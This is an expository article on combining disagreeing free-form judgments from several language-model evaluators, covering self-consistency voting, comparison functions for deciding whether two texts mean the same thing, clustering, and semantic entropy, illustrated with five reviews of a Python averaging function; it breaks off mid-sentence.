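# Combining disagreeing free-form judgments from several language-model evaluators

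## What free-form judgments are and why they cannot be averaged

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. An evaluator is a language model used to assess a piece of work, such as an essay, a medical answer or a block of code. Developers use evaluators to compare models, produce reward signals for training and pick the best of several answers. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to the weaknesses of older automatic metrics and human review. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, which misses much of what makes an open-ended answer good, and human reviewers are slow and expensive.

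A free-form judgment is an assessment written in open text, with no fixed list of permitted answers. When several evaluators review the same work, or one evaluator reviews it several times, the texts often disagree. Combining them into a single result requires an aggregation rule. Such a rule is easy to write for numbers, which can be averaged, but for texts someone must first decide which ones count as the same.

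### What an evaluator returns

Li and colleagues write the evaluator as a function:

$$(Y, E, F) = \mathrm{Eval}(T, C, X, R)$$

Here $X$ is the work under review, $C$ the criteria, $R$ an optional reference answer, and $T$ the mode (one item at a time, two side by side, or a whole list). The outputs are a result $Y$, an explanation $E$ and feedback $F$ (suggestions for improvement), though an evaluator need not produce all three. The formal definition in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) allows $Y$ to be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. In practice, most judgments are a verdict with reasons, a list of flaws, or a better answer.

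*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prompts for written feedback against a rubric, then a whole number from 0 to 4. The feedback gives the reasons, and the number is the verdict, the part that a program can code as a label, score or preference. The reasons do not always support the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to check whether each critique supported its own true-or-false verdict on medical and scientific answers. Evaluators that gave the verdict first were more consistent in seven of eight settings than those that gave the critique first. A model that has already given its verdict may write reasons to fit it, which could explain the consistency. But rationalisation is probably not the full explanation, because the verdict-first order also had the highest accuracy of the three formats tested in five of the eight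 settings.

A list of flaws may contain no verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to review code. CriticGPT quotes each passage where it finds a problem and attaches a comment. In one example, the code was supposed to open files only inside a certain directory, and it checked this by looking at how the file path began. CriticGPT pointed out that a symbolic link or a directory with a similar name would get around the check. Each such claim is a critique point. The reader still has to decide whether, say, three small critique points add up to "this code is wrong".

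An evaluator can also respond with a better answer or with advice for writing one. Zhang and colleagues had a judge pick one to three improvement codes from a list of eight and turn them into concrete advice. The model that had written the original answer then revised it once. The mean score from a separate grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. One model gave the advice and another did the rewriting, but in other systems that Li and colleagues survey, such as Self-Refine, one model does both. A rewritten answer is the hardest kind of judgment to compare, because the criticism is only implicit in what changed.

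### Five reviews of one function

The following Python function is supposed to return the average of a list of numbers:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose that five evaluators review it.

| Evaluator | Judgment |
|---|---|
| A | Crashes on an empty list. |
| B | There is no guard for a length of zero, so `average([])` raises a ZeroDivisionError. |
| C | Check that the caller passed at least one number before dividing; with none, the function breaks. |
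| D | Correct. It adds up the values and divides by how many there are. |
| E | The division truncates, so `average([1, 2])` gives 1 instead of 1.5. |

A, B and C are correct on the facts, since an empty list has length zero and Python raises an error on division by zero. Whether this is a defect is arguable, because Python's `statistics.mean` also raises an error on empty data. A reviewer who thinks an error is the proper response to an empty list could accept everything A, B and C wrote and still agree with D.

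E is wrong, but would have been right about Python 2, where a slash between two integers rounded the result down. *PEP 238* (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001) called this a design bug and proposed the change that Python 3 adopted, which makes the slash give the true quotient. A model trained on a lot of old Python code could plausibly repeat E's complaint every time someone asks.

### Scores, labels and texts

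If the five evaluators had returned scores from 0 to 4, say 2, 2, 3, 4 and 1, the mean would be 2.4. If they had returned labels, the result would be four votes for "flawed" and one for "correct". Labels have no mean, but a majority vote would still give "flawed". According to the documentation of Python's *statistics* module, the mode, or most common value, is the module's only statistic that also works on non-numeric data.

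The texts in the table have no mean, because they cannot be added and divided, and no mode, because each string occurs exactly once. A majority appears only after someone decides which texts are equivalent, and the counts depend on that decision. Treating A, B and C as equivalent gives counts of three, one and one. A reader who cares only whether a reviewer found something wrong gets four against one, with E's false claim counted alongside three true ones. A stricter reader might separate C, which recommends a check, from A and B, which report a crash, and get two, one, one and one.

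Real code review has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark study of code review, reports that comments describe similar defects in different words or only imply them, so automatic metrics undercount the comments that identify a real defect. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, call matching the central challenge in evaluating such reviews. Their program first pairs a finding with a known bug if they are in the same file, are within five lines of each other and have compatible problem types. This settles about 70% of cases, and a language model decides the ambiguous rest. The first step can settle that many because every finding includes a file name and a line range. A paragraph about the quality of an argument has neither, so matching it to another depends entirely on a comparison function, a rule that takes two texts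 and returns how far they agree in meaning.

### Self-consistency and where it stops

The starting point for much of this work is a method for questions with short answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to reason step by step before answering and sampled its response many times, with some randomness, so that the reasoning differed from one sample to the next. A small program then extracted the final answer from each response, typically whatever followed the words "The answer is", and threw the reasoning away. The most frequent answer won. With $m$ samples and extracted answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the rule is

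$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a 60-mile bicycle trip includes a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. The model's most likely response was 40 miles. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25 miles, one by subtracting both end stretches from 60 and the other by locating the second stop at mile 45. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's own length-adjusted probability for the response did not help, giving 74.1%.

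Wang and colleagues' explanation is that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy on GSM8K, so low agreement can be used as a warning that the answer may be wrong. These results cover short answers that a program can compare character by character, and Wang and colleagues state that the method needs a fixed set of answers. They suggested that it could extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two texts agree.

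*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where voting on free-form answers fails. The answer to a question is a list of names, and no two of the sampled lists are the same. Several names recur across the lists, so the answers partly agree, but a rule that compares whole answers gives each list one vote, and none wins.

The five reviews also tie, because they contain no final answer to extract and the indicator is therefore 0 for every pair. The standard method, as Chen and colleagues ran it, breaks ties by choosing the first response in the list, so A would win only because it is at the top of the table.

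One fix is to make every evaluator end with a fixed label. The vote then comes out four to one for "flawed", but it loses everything the evaluators wrote about why. Chen and colleagues describe a neater fix from earlier work on computer programs, which is to run all the candidate programs on the same inputs and group those whose outputs match. Reviews can't be run, so this method can't show whether two of them mean the same thing. It is sometimes possible to test whether a review's claims are true, here by calling `average([])` and `average([1, 2])`, but most of the work that people give to evaluators can't be checked this way.

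### One model many times, or many models

It matters where the five reviews came from. Wang and colleagues called their method a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from a single model. If A to E are five samples from one model, their differences are within-evaluator disagreement, and the three reviews about empty lists give a rough estimate of how often this model raises that point. Fifty more samples would sharpen the estimate but reveal little about whether the model is right. If the model behind E had learned division from Python 2, it might return E's complaint in all five samples, and the unanimous vote would be wrong.

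In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) noted this limit of their own method, which also samples a single model and varies only the random seed. The method detects wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that another seed would have produced a different answer, but not errors that the model makes consistently.

If the five reviews come from five different models, there may also be between-evaluator disagreement, the variation that remains because different models tend to express different meanings. Agreement among A, B and C then comes from three models instead of one, though they may have been trained on much the same text. Adding models also does not guarantee a better result. When Wang and colleagues combined answers from several models, the result was much worse than sampling repeatedly from one.

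Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart requires sampling each model more than once. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* has a suitable dataset, with 30 evaluations from each of two small models for each of 1,000 prompt-response pairs, so both the spread within each model and the gap between the models can be measured. Zhang and colleagues measured only the spread within a model, by calling the same judge five times on each item and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of calls. Judges that returned only a verdict were the most consistent across calls. Asking for a critique as well seems to add some variation, even in the verdict.

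### What aggregation can produce

An aggregation rule for texts can return several quite different things, and it helps to settle which one is wanted before choosing a method.

A selected text is one of the originals. For the five reviews, this might be B, which makes the most common point precisely. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, select a text by converting each sampled text into a vector, grouping the vectors, and returning the text nearest the centre of the largest group. The averaging happens among the vectors, so the output is still a text that a model wrote. Selection cannot combine a good point from one review with a good point from another.

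A model might read all five reviews and write in a new review that the function fails on empty input and otherwise works, which is arguably better than any of the originals. But it might also repeat E's error or add a claim that appears in none of the five.

A distribution over positions includes the minority views: three fifths for the empty list, one fifth for "correct", and one fifth for truncation. It suits a reader who will make the final decision and wants to know the alternatives. A disagreement score reduces that distribution to a single number that rises as the evaluators diverge. The score doesn't identify the work's flaws, but it helps in deciding how far to trust an answer. Farquhar and colleagues use theirs to identify questions a model should decline to answer.

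### Precision, recall and AUROC

Precision and recall measure how accurate and complete a list of flaws is. Kumar and colleagues define precision as the fraction of an evaluator's findings that match real problems, and recall as the fraction of the real problems that the evaluator found. If a program has six bugs and a critique lists four, three of them real, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/6. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same ratios to the points in a critique, but uses a reference critique instead of a list of real problems.

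Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. Both ratios also depend on someone deciding which findings match which problems. If a matcher doesn't recognise C's wording as the empty-list problem, C's precision and recall fall to zero, even though C found the problem.

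AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used to evaluate disagreement scores and other signals of uncertainty. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every score would leave it at 0.75. A user therefore can't tell from a high AUROC at what score to stop trusting an answer.

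## Deciding whether two judgments mean the same thing

The five reviews give counts of three, one and one only after someone decides that A, B and C are equivalent. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, treat that decision as a separate part of the method. They write a disagreement score as

$$U = F(S)$$

where $S$ is a matrix of comparisons and $F$ is the aggregation rule that reduces it to one number. For $N$ texts written in response to a question $x$, the comparison function $s$ fills the matrix pair by pair:

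$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x)$$

If A, B and C are equivalent, the matrix for the five reviews is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A simple $F$ would count the blocks of ones and return 3. Semantic entropy and kernel measures are more refined versions of $F$. Most research has gone into $F$, as Hoche and colleagues point out, while $s$ is usually a model built for another purpose. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) describes the same two steps in methods that compare the reasoning of automatic graders, and notes that each definition of the pairwise relation gives a different notion of similarity.

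### Four comparison functions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model is a classifier that reads two texts and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question:

$$s(y_i, y_j \mid x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ x \wedge y_i \models y_j \ \text{ and } \ x \wedge y_j \models y_i, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

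A check for entailment has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Another option is to compare embeddings. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector $\phi$, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = \frac{\phi_i \cdot \phi_j}{\lVert \phi_i \rVert \, \lVert \phi_j \rVert}$$

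A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. A program that needs a yes or no must apply a threshold to the similarity, such as 0.5. The vectors can also come from the internal states of the model that wrote the answers.

A general-purpose language model can also make the comparison when prompted. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. For sentence-length answers, they preferred this to a specialised NLI model because GPT-3.5's labels agreed well with those of human raters. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the entailment question with whether the two answers "give the same answer to the question", and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as a graded score.

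The last option is an encoder that converts each answer, together with the question, into a vector. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) put the question before each answer and used a ready-made encoder. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for the purpose.

| Comparison function | Output | Model runs for 20 texts, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment (NLI) | Yes or no | 380 |
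| Cosine of plain embeddings | Graded | 20 |
| Language model asked if two texts match | Yes or no, or graded | 190 |
| Encoder that reads the question | Graded | 20 |

Comparing twenty texts by entailment takes 380 model runs, because they form 190 pairs and each pair needs a run in both directions. An encoder runs once per text, and computing the 190 cosines then takes little time. The number of runs therefore grows with $N^2$ for entailment and with $N$ for an encoder. Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds per question with an NLI model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with their encoder. A second is tolerable for twenty short answers, but a thousand critique points would need 999,000 entailment runs. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which clusters large sets of claims, reduces the number by using a fast encoder to find each claim's nearest neighbours and running the entailment model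 only on those.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several of these functions with a human annotator, who sorted model responses by meaning for 131 questions that each had more than one acceptable short answer. On questions where the responses had several meanings, the clusters from an NLI model agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs, and those from a language model on 84%. Embeddings can do nearly as well if the distance threshold is well chosen. They reached 82% with a strict threshold, but only 66% with one three times as loose.

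### Greedy clustering of the five reviews

Most methods use the comparisons to group texts that count as having the same meaning into semantic clusters. The usual algorithm is greedy. It takes the texts in order, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and puts it in the first cluster that matches. If none matches, the text starts a new cluster.

Suppose the comparison function is strict two-way entailment. Review A ("Crashes on an empty list") starts the first cluster. B entails A, because a function that raises a ZeroDivisionError on an empty list does crash on one. But A doesn't entail B, since A mentions neither the missing guard nor the type of error, so B starts a second cluster. C recommends a check, which neither A nor B does, so it starts a third. D and E don't match any other review either, which leaves five clusters of one, the same tie that came from comparing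 the strings character by character.

A looser function would fix this, but it can match A with B and B with C without matching A with C. B reports the crash, as A does, and the missing check, as C does. Suppose the embeddings of A and B are 35 degrees apart, and those of B and C are another 35 degrees apart in the same direction. The cosine is then 0.82 for each of these pairs and 0.34 for A and C, so with a threshold of 0.5, A and C do not match.

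| Order of texts | Clusters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, B}, {C} |
| B, A, C | {A, B, C} |
| C, B, A | {B, C}, {A} |

Nothing about the reviews changed between the rows. If B comes first, the empty-list problem has three supporters, and otherwise it has two.

Farquhar and colleagues justify comparing with only one member of each cluster on the grounds that equivalence is transitive, so if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. But "similar enough" is not transitive, and an entailment model's errors can also break transitivity.

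Several papers change the rule for joining a cluster. *What and Whose Knowledge?* lets a claim join if it matches any member. This can produce long chains whose ends have little in common, so a second algorithm breaks up the larger clusters. *Credal Large Language Models* takes the answers in order of probability and compares each new answer with the most probable member of a cluster. This makes the order less arbitrary, but the paper acknowledges that the method still assumes matching is transitive.

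Raveendran and colleagues drop the greedy pass and cluster all the embeddings at once with k-medoids, an algorithm that builds each cluster around one of the answers. Their method has to choose the number of clusters, and it rejects any solution that contains a loose cluster. Their uncertainty score had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, all with short answers. Many margins were tiny (0.796 against 0.791 in one case), and the method chose its thresholds by AUROC separately for each combination, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. These results are decent evidence that embeddings can replace entailment for short answers, and weaker evidence that they are better.

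### Where borrowed comparison functions fail

Hoche and colleagues built test pairs to show how each ready-made function fails. For the sentence encoder, they took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact in each. For example, one answer credits *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin, and the altered version credits it to Alfred Wallace in otherwise identical words. The mean cosine similarity of these contradictory pairs was 0.91.

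For internal states, they looked for pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, that ended in the same four words. One example is "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film." They found 491 such pairs, whose vectors had a mean similarity of 0.87. Each vector came from the last word of an answer, so the shared ending seems to have outweighed the name at the start.

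The NLI model had the opposite problem. When Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest, the mean entailment score, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. In one pair, the short answer was "Charles Darwin" and the long one added that he published the book in 1859. The NLI model is right in a sense, because "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail a publication date, but the date is irrelevant to the question of who wrote the book.

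No threshold on this sentence encoder's scores can reliably separate equivalent pairs from contradictory ones. Despite the score of 0.91, a threshold of 0.95 could still separate contradictions from paraphrases. But the encoder gave a mean of only 0.36 to pairs that matched a full sentence with the bare name it contained, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", so it rated many equivalent pairs far below many contradictory ones.

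These pairs are deliberately hard, and ordinary samples are easier. In Hoche and colleagues' main experiment, the mean AUROC with the plain sentence encoder was still 0.68, about the same as with the best method based on entailment. The length problem probably matters more for judgments than for trivia. Farquhar and colleagues kept answers similar in length by asking for a single brief sentence, but one reviewer may write six words and another six paragraphs.

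### Training an encoder on right and wrong answers

Having people label thousands of answer pairs as equivalent or different is expensive, so Hoche and colleagues inferred the labels from whether each answer was correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,160 factual questions ten times each, and a larger model marked every answer against a reference. If a question has one correct answer, any two correct responses must mean the same thing, and a correct response must differ in meaning from an incorrect one. Two incorrect responses may be wrong in different ways, so the method never assumes that they match.

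This left 1,720 questions with at least two correct responses and one incorrect response. Each training example is a triplet: a correct response $a$, another correct response $p$, and an incorrect response $n$ to the same question. The encoder learns by reducing the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\ s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

If the similarity is 0.9 for the wrong response and 0.8 for the right one, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the right response's similarity is higher by at least 0.2. Because $a$ and $n$ share a topic and often most of their wording, the encoder can separate them only by using the fact that answers the question. When the incorrect responses came from other questions, the mean AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

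Hoche and colleagues then added the encoder to seven existing uncertainty methods and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset, none of which had been used for training. AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best modified method averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best original method. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73.

Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison function, not the aggregation rule, limits these methods. Their results mostly support this. With the new encoder, the best and worst of the methods that compare several answers differed by only about 0.035 in AUROC, while changing the encoder had added at least 0.07 to each. The threshold for joining a cluster also mattered a lot. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased one clustering method's AUROC from 0.724 to 0.751, nearly matching the best method. They kept 0.5 for their main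 results to avoid tuning on the test data.

All of this evidence comes from short factual answers, some of them about images. The training recipe doesn't carry over to critiques because it depends on every correct answer meaning the same thing. A program with six bugs has at least six correct critique points, and an encoder trained to place correct critiques close together would learn to treat different bugs as the same. Someone would have to label which critique points match, or find another source of labels.

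### Matching critiques

For critiques, researchers usually ask a language model to match them. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) extracted critique points from reviews of scientific papers, then gave one model all the points about a paper and asked it to group those that raised the same problem in the same part of the paper. Its groupings had 83.6% precision and 78.4% recall against the majority view of three other models. These figures measure agreement between models, so they could count shared mistakes as correct. In a human check of an earlier system, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), GPT-4 matched the comments in 760 pairs of reviews with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 88.7%.

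The choice of model also affects the measured overlap between reviews. When Gusev had each of the three other models extract and group the points itself, the overlap between two reviews of the same paper ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, compared with 11.1% for the main model. With all four models, the measured overlap rose from one year to the next at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A comparison function can therefore be good enough to show a trend even if the actual level of agreement remains uncertain.

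Matching two free-form critiques is harder than checking reviews for a known flaw, because the critiques come with no record of what was wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in papers and asked three models whether each review had caught them. The models' yes-or-no votes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 on machine-learning papers. The paper attributes this agreement to the "objective key", an exact record of the planted errors.

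### A date, a longer critique and a difference in severity

Farquhar and colleagues give an example where two-way entailment is too strict. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two clusters and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. They say the difference was probably irrelevant here, though it would matter in some contexts.

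One remedy is to accept entailment in one direction. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) takes the higher of the two entailment scores, because an answer with extra information can still contain the same relevant content. For claims from longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues similarly required that one claim entail the other and that neither contradict the other.

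But this makes a vague answer equivalent to answers that contradict each other. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first in a greedy pass, the two dates end up in the same cluster. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring logical relations between answers that aren't paraphrases. Leaving $S$ asymmetric can preserve that information, with a 1 from the date to the year and a 0 from the year to the date.

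Critiques often contain one another in the same way. Suppose a sixth reviewer writes, "Crashes on an empty list, and the division truncates." This review entails both A and E, but neither of them entails it. Two-way entailment would put it in a cluster of its own, although it agrees with A on one point. One-way entailment would match it with both A and E, which groups a true complaint with a false one. Both tests fail because the review makes two claims, and a single yes or no can't describe how each of them relates to the claim in A or E.

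Matching critique points instead of whole reviews avoids this. The matching instructions in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) allow one concern to match several others if it combines their points. They also forbid pairing a criticism with a strength, and they reject vague overlap such as two concerns that both mention "experiments". The matches still have to become a score, and here containment comes up again. Gusev divides the number of shared problems by the size of the smaller set:

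$$o(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{\min(|G_A|, |G_B|)}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of problems that the two reviews raise. A review with one point has an overlap of 1 with a review that makes the same point and three more. Dividing by the four distinct problems in the two reviews would give 1/4. The first number suits someone who wants to know whether the shorter review added anything, and the second someone who wants to know whether the reviews are interchangeable.

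Severity is harder, because two reviewers can agree on every fact about a flaw and still make opposite decisions. One might write that the function crashes on an empty list and nobody should use it, and another that it crashes on an empty list but no caller will ever pass one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of published papers, first marking each as correct or incorrect and then rating the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale. The same approach works for comparing judgments, by matching the flaws first and recording severity as a separate label. This seems especially sensible for AI reviewers, since Kim and colleagues list inflating minor issues among these reviewers' recurring weaknesses.

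### Equivalent for what purpose

As these cases show, whether two texts are equivalent, and so belong in one cluster, depends on the question being asked as well as on the texts. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer to "In which year?" but different answers to "On which day?" The two reviews that differ in severity agree on "What is wrong with this code?" but disagree on "Should we use it?"

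When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without the question, the mean AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742, perhaps because a short factual answer usually reveals what the question was. A review reveals much less about what was asked. Reviewers mostly get a broad request such as "Review this function", and nearly any difference between two reviews could matter to somebody. So the system's designer has to supply a narrower question for the comparison function, such as "Do these reviews identify the same input that causes a failure?"

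The entailment test should include the question but not the evidence that settles it, which here is the code. The code by itself implies that an empty list causes an error, so given the code, "This function has two lines" entails A. A also entails that remark, because the code implies it too. A perfect entailment model would therefore put every true remark about the function into one cluster.

The narrower question also determines how fine the clusters should be. Raveendran and colleagues note that overly coarse clusters hide disagreement, while overly fine ones show disagreement where there is none. Which error is worse depends on the use. A system that holds back doubtful judgments for a person to check can tolerate some false alarms, so it should separate judgments when unsure whether they match. A system that lists flaws for a programmer should merge more readily, because printing the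 same complaint five times would annoy its user. In either case, thresholds from trivia questions are a poor guide, and a few hundred hand-labelled pairs of judgments from the actual evaluators would be a better one.

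## Measuring disagreement by counting meanings

Once the reviews are clustered, the cluster sizes show how much the evaluators disagree. The next review's meaning is easy to predict if nearly all the reviews fall in one cluster, and hard to predict if they are spread evenly over many. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures this unpredictability.

### Shannon entropy and semantic entropy

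An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\ln p$. A certain outcome has a surprise of 0, and an outcome with a probability of one in five has a surprise of 1.61. Shannon entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ outcomes are equally likely.

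Semantic entropy treats each semantic cluster as an outcome. In its discrete version, $p_k$ is the share of the texts that fall in cluster $k$. With A, B and C in one cluster and D and E on their own, the five reviews give

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

A program that compared the strings character by character would count five different texts and return $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. Grouping the same reviews differently gives other values.

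| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) | Divided by ln 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a fault, or did not | 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| A, B and C together | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| C separate from A and B | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Every text separate | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The reviews are the same in every row, but the score more than triples from the first row to the last, so a semantic entropy is hard to interpret without knowing the clustering rule.

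The last column puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of samples, as does *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false model output. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of clusters instead, which would turn 0.95 into 0.86. This second scale gives any even split the maximum score of 1, whether the texts fall into two clusters or ten, so scores from the two scales are not comparable.

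The original version of semantic entropy weights each text by the probability that the model gave it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks quickly with length. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a review of 6 tokens would have a probability of 1 in 64, and one of 60 tokens about 1 in $10^{18}$. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities over the $T_i$ tokens of text $i$, then add up the resulting weights in each cluster:

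$$w_i = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ln P(\text{token}_t)\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in C_k} w_i}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

If A, B and C together had 80% of the total weight, D 15% and E 5%, the entropy of the five reviews would fall from 0.95 to 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues admit that averaging over length has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. This averaging would matter more for critiques than for their one-sentence answers, because critiques vary so much in length.

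The weights also require token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't supply, and they make sense only when all the texts come from one model. The discrete version seems to work nearly as well. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results from both versions, and McCabe and colleagues found that the two produced almost the same distribution over clusters on average. The weighted version was somewhat more robust when a very rare meaning appeared too often in the sample by chance.

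### The 2024 experiments

The 2024 study tested semantic entropy, which three of its four authors had introduced the year before. Its larger test used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 400 test questions. The model answered each question ten times with high randomness, and the entropy was calculated from these answers. It also gave one "best" answer with very little randomness, which was checked against the reference answer.

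Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the texts without clustering them. P(True), which shows the model its own answer along with the ten alternatives and takes the probability the model assigns to "True", scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. Semantic entropy's advantage was steady across model families and sizes, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81.

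Semantic entropy improves on naive entropy because it doesn't count different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. For example, when asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, a model answered "the industrial sector" in several wordings. Naive entropy flagged the answer as doubtful, but semantic entropy did not.

Several of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld them because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Withholding the passages suited the method, because the models had to guess more often, which produces the arbitrary errors that the method can detect. The 0.790 is therefore a result for short factual answers from models working without the evidence, whereas an evaluator usually has the work it is judging in front of it.

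### Splitting a long text into claims

A long text contains many claims, and two samples will rarely agree on all of them. Resampling each sentence doesn't help much, because one sample may describe a person's family and another their career, even if the model has little uncertainty about either.

Farquhar and colleagues scored factual claims by turning them back into questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A program extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies, and the researchers marked each as true or false by hand. For every claim, a model wrote several questions that the claim might have answered. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

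This score had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, and than a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. When the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims or more, P(True) did slightly better on the rest. The experiment shows that the idea works, but it used 150 claims from one model, which is too little to tell how well the idea would work elsewhere.

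The same procedure could test a critique point. E's complaint becomes the question "What does `average([1, 2])` return?", and the model answers it three times. If all three answers are 1.5, the clusters, counting E's claim, have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. If two answers are 1.5 and one is 1, the clusters have sizes 2 and 2, and the entropy is 0.69. So the claim gets a lower doubt score when all three answers contradict it than when only two do. Entropy depends only on cluster sizes, not on which cluster contains the claim, so a system that checks critiques should record that separately.

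### Results from 2026

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty measures, still treats semantic entropy as the foundational method of its family, but the method has performed worse in recent comparisons than it did in 2024. In experiments by Hoche and colleagues, the standard version averaged 0.61 and scored 0.49 on one set of web questions, slightly worse than chance. Their trained encoder raised that 0.49 to 0.72, so at least part of the decline comes from poor clusters.

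Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve models on questions about images. Semantic entropy averaged 0.71 with ten samples and 0.68 with five. P(True), here without the alternative answers, also averaged 0.71, at about a fifth of the cost. The ranking changed with the length of the answer:

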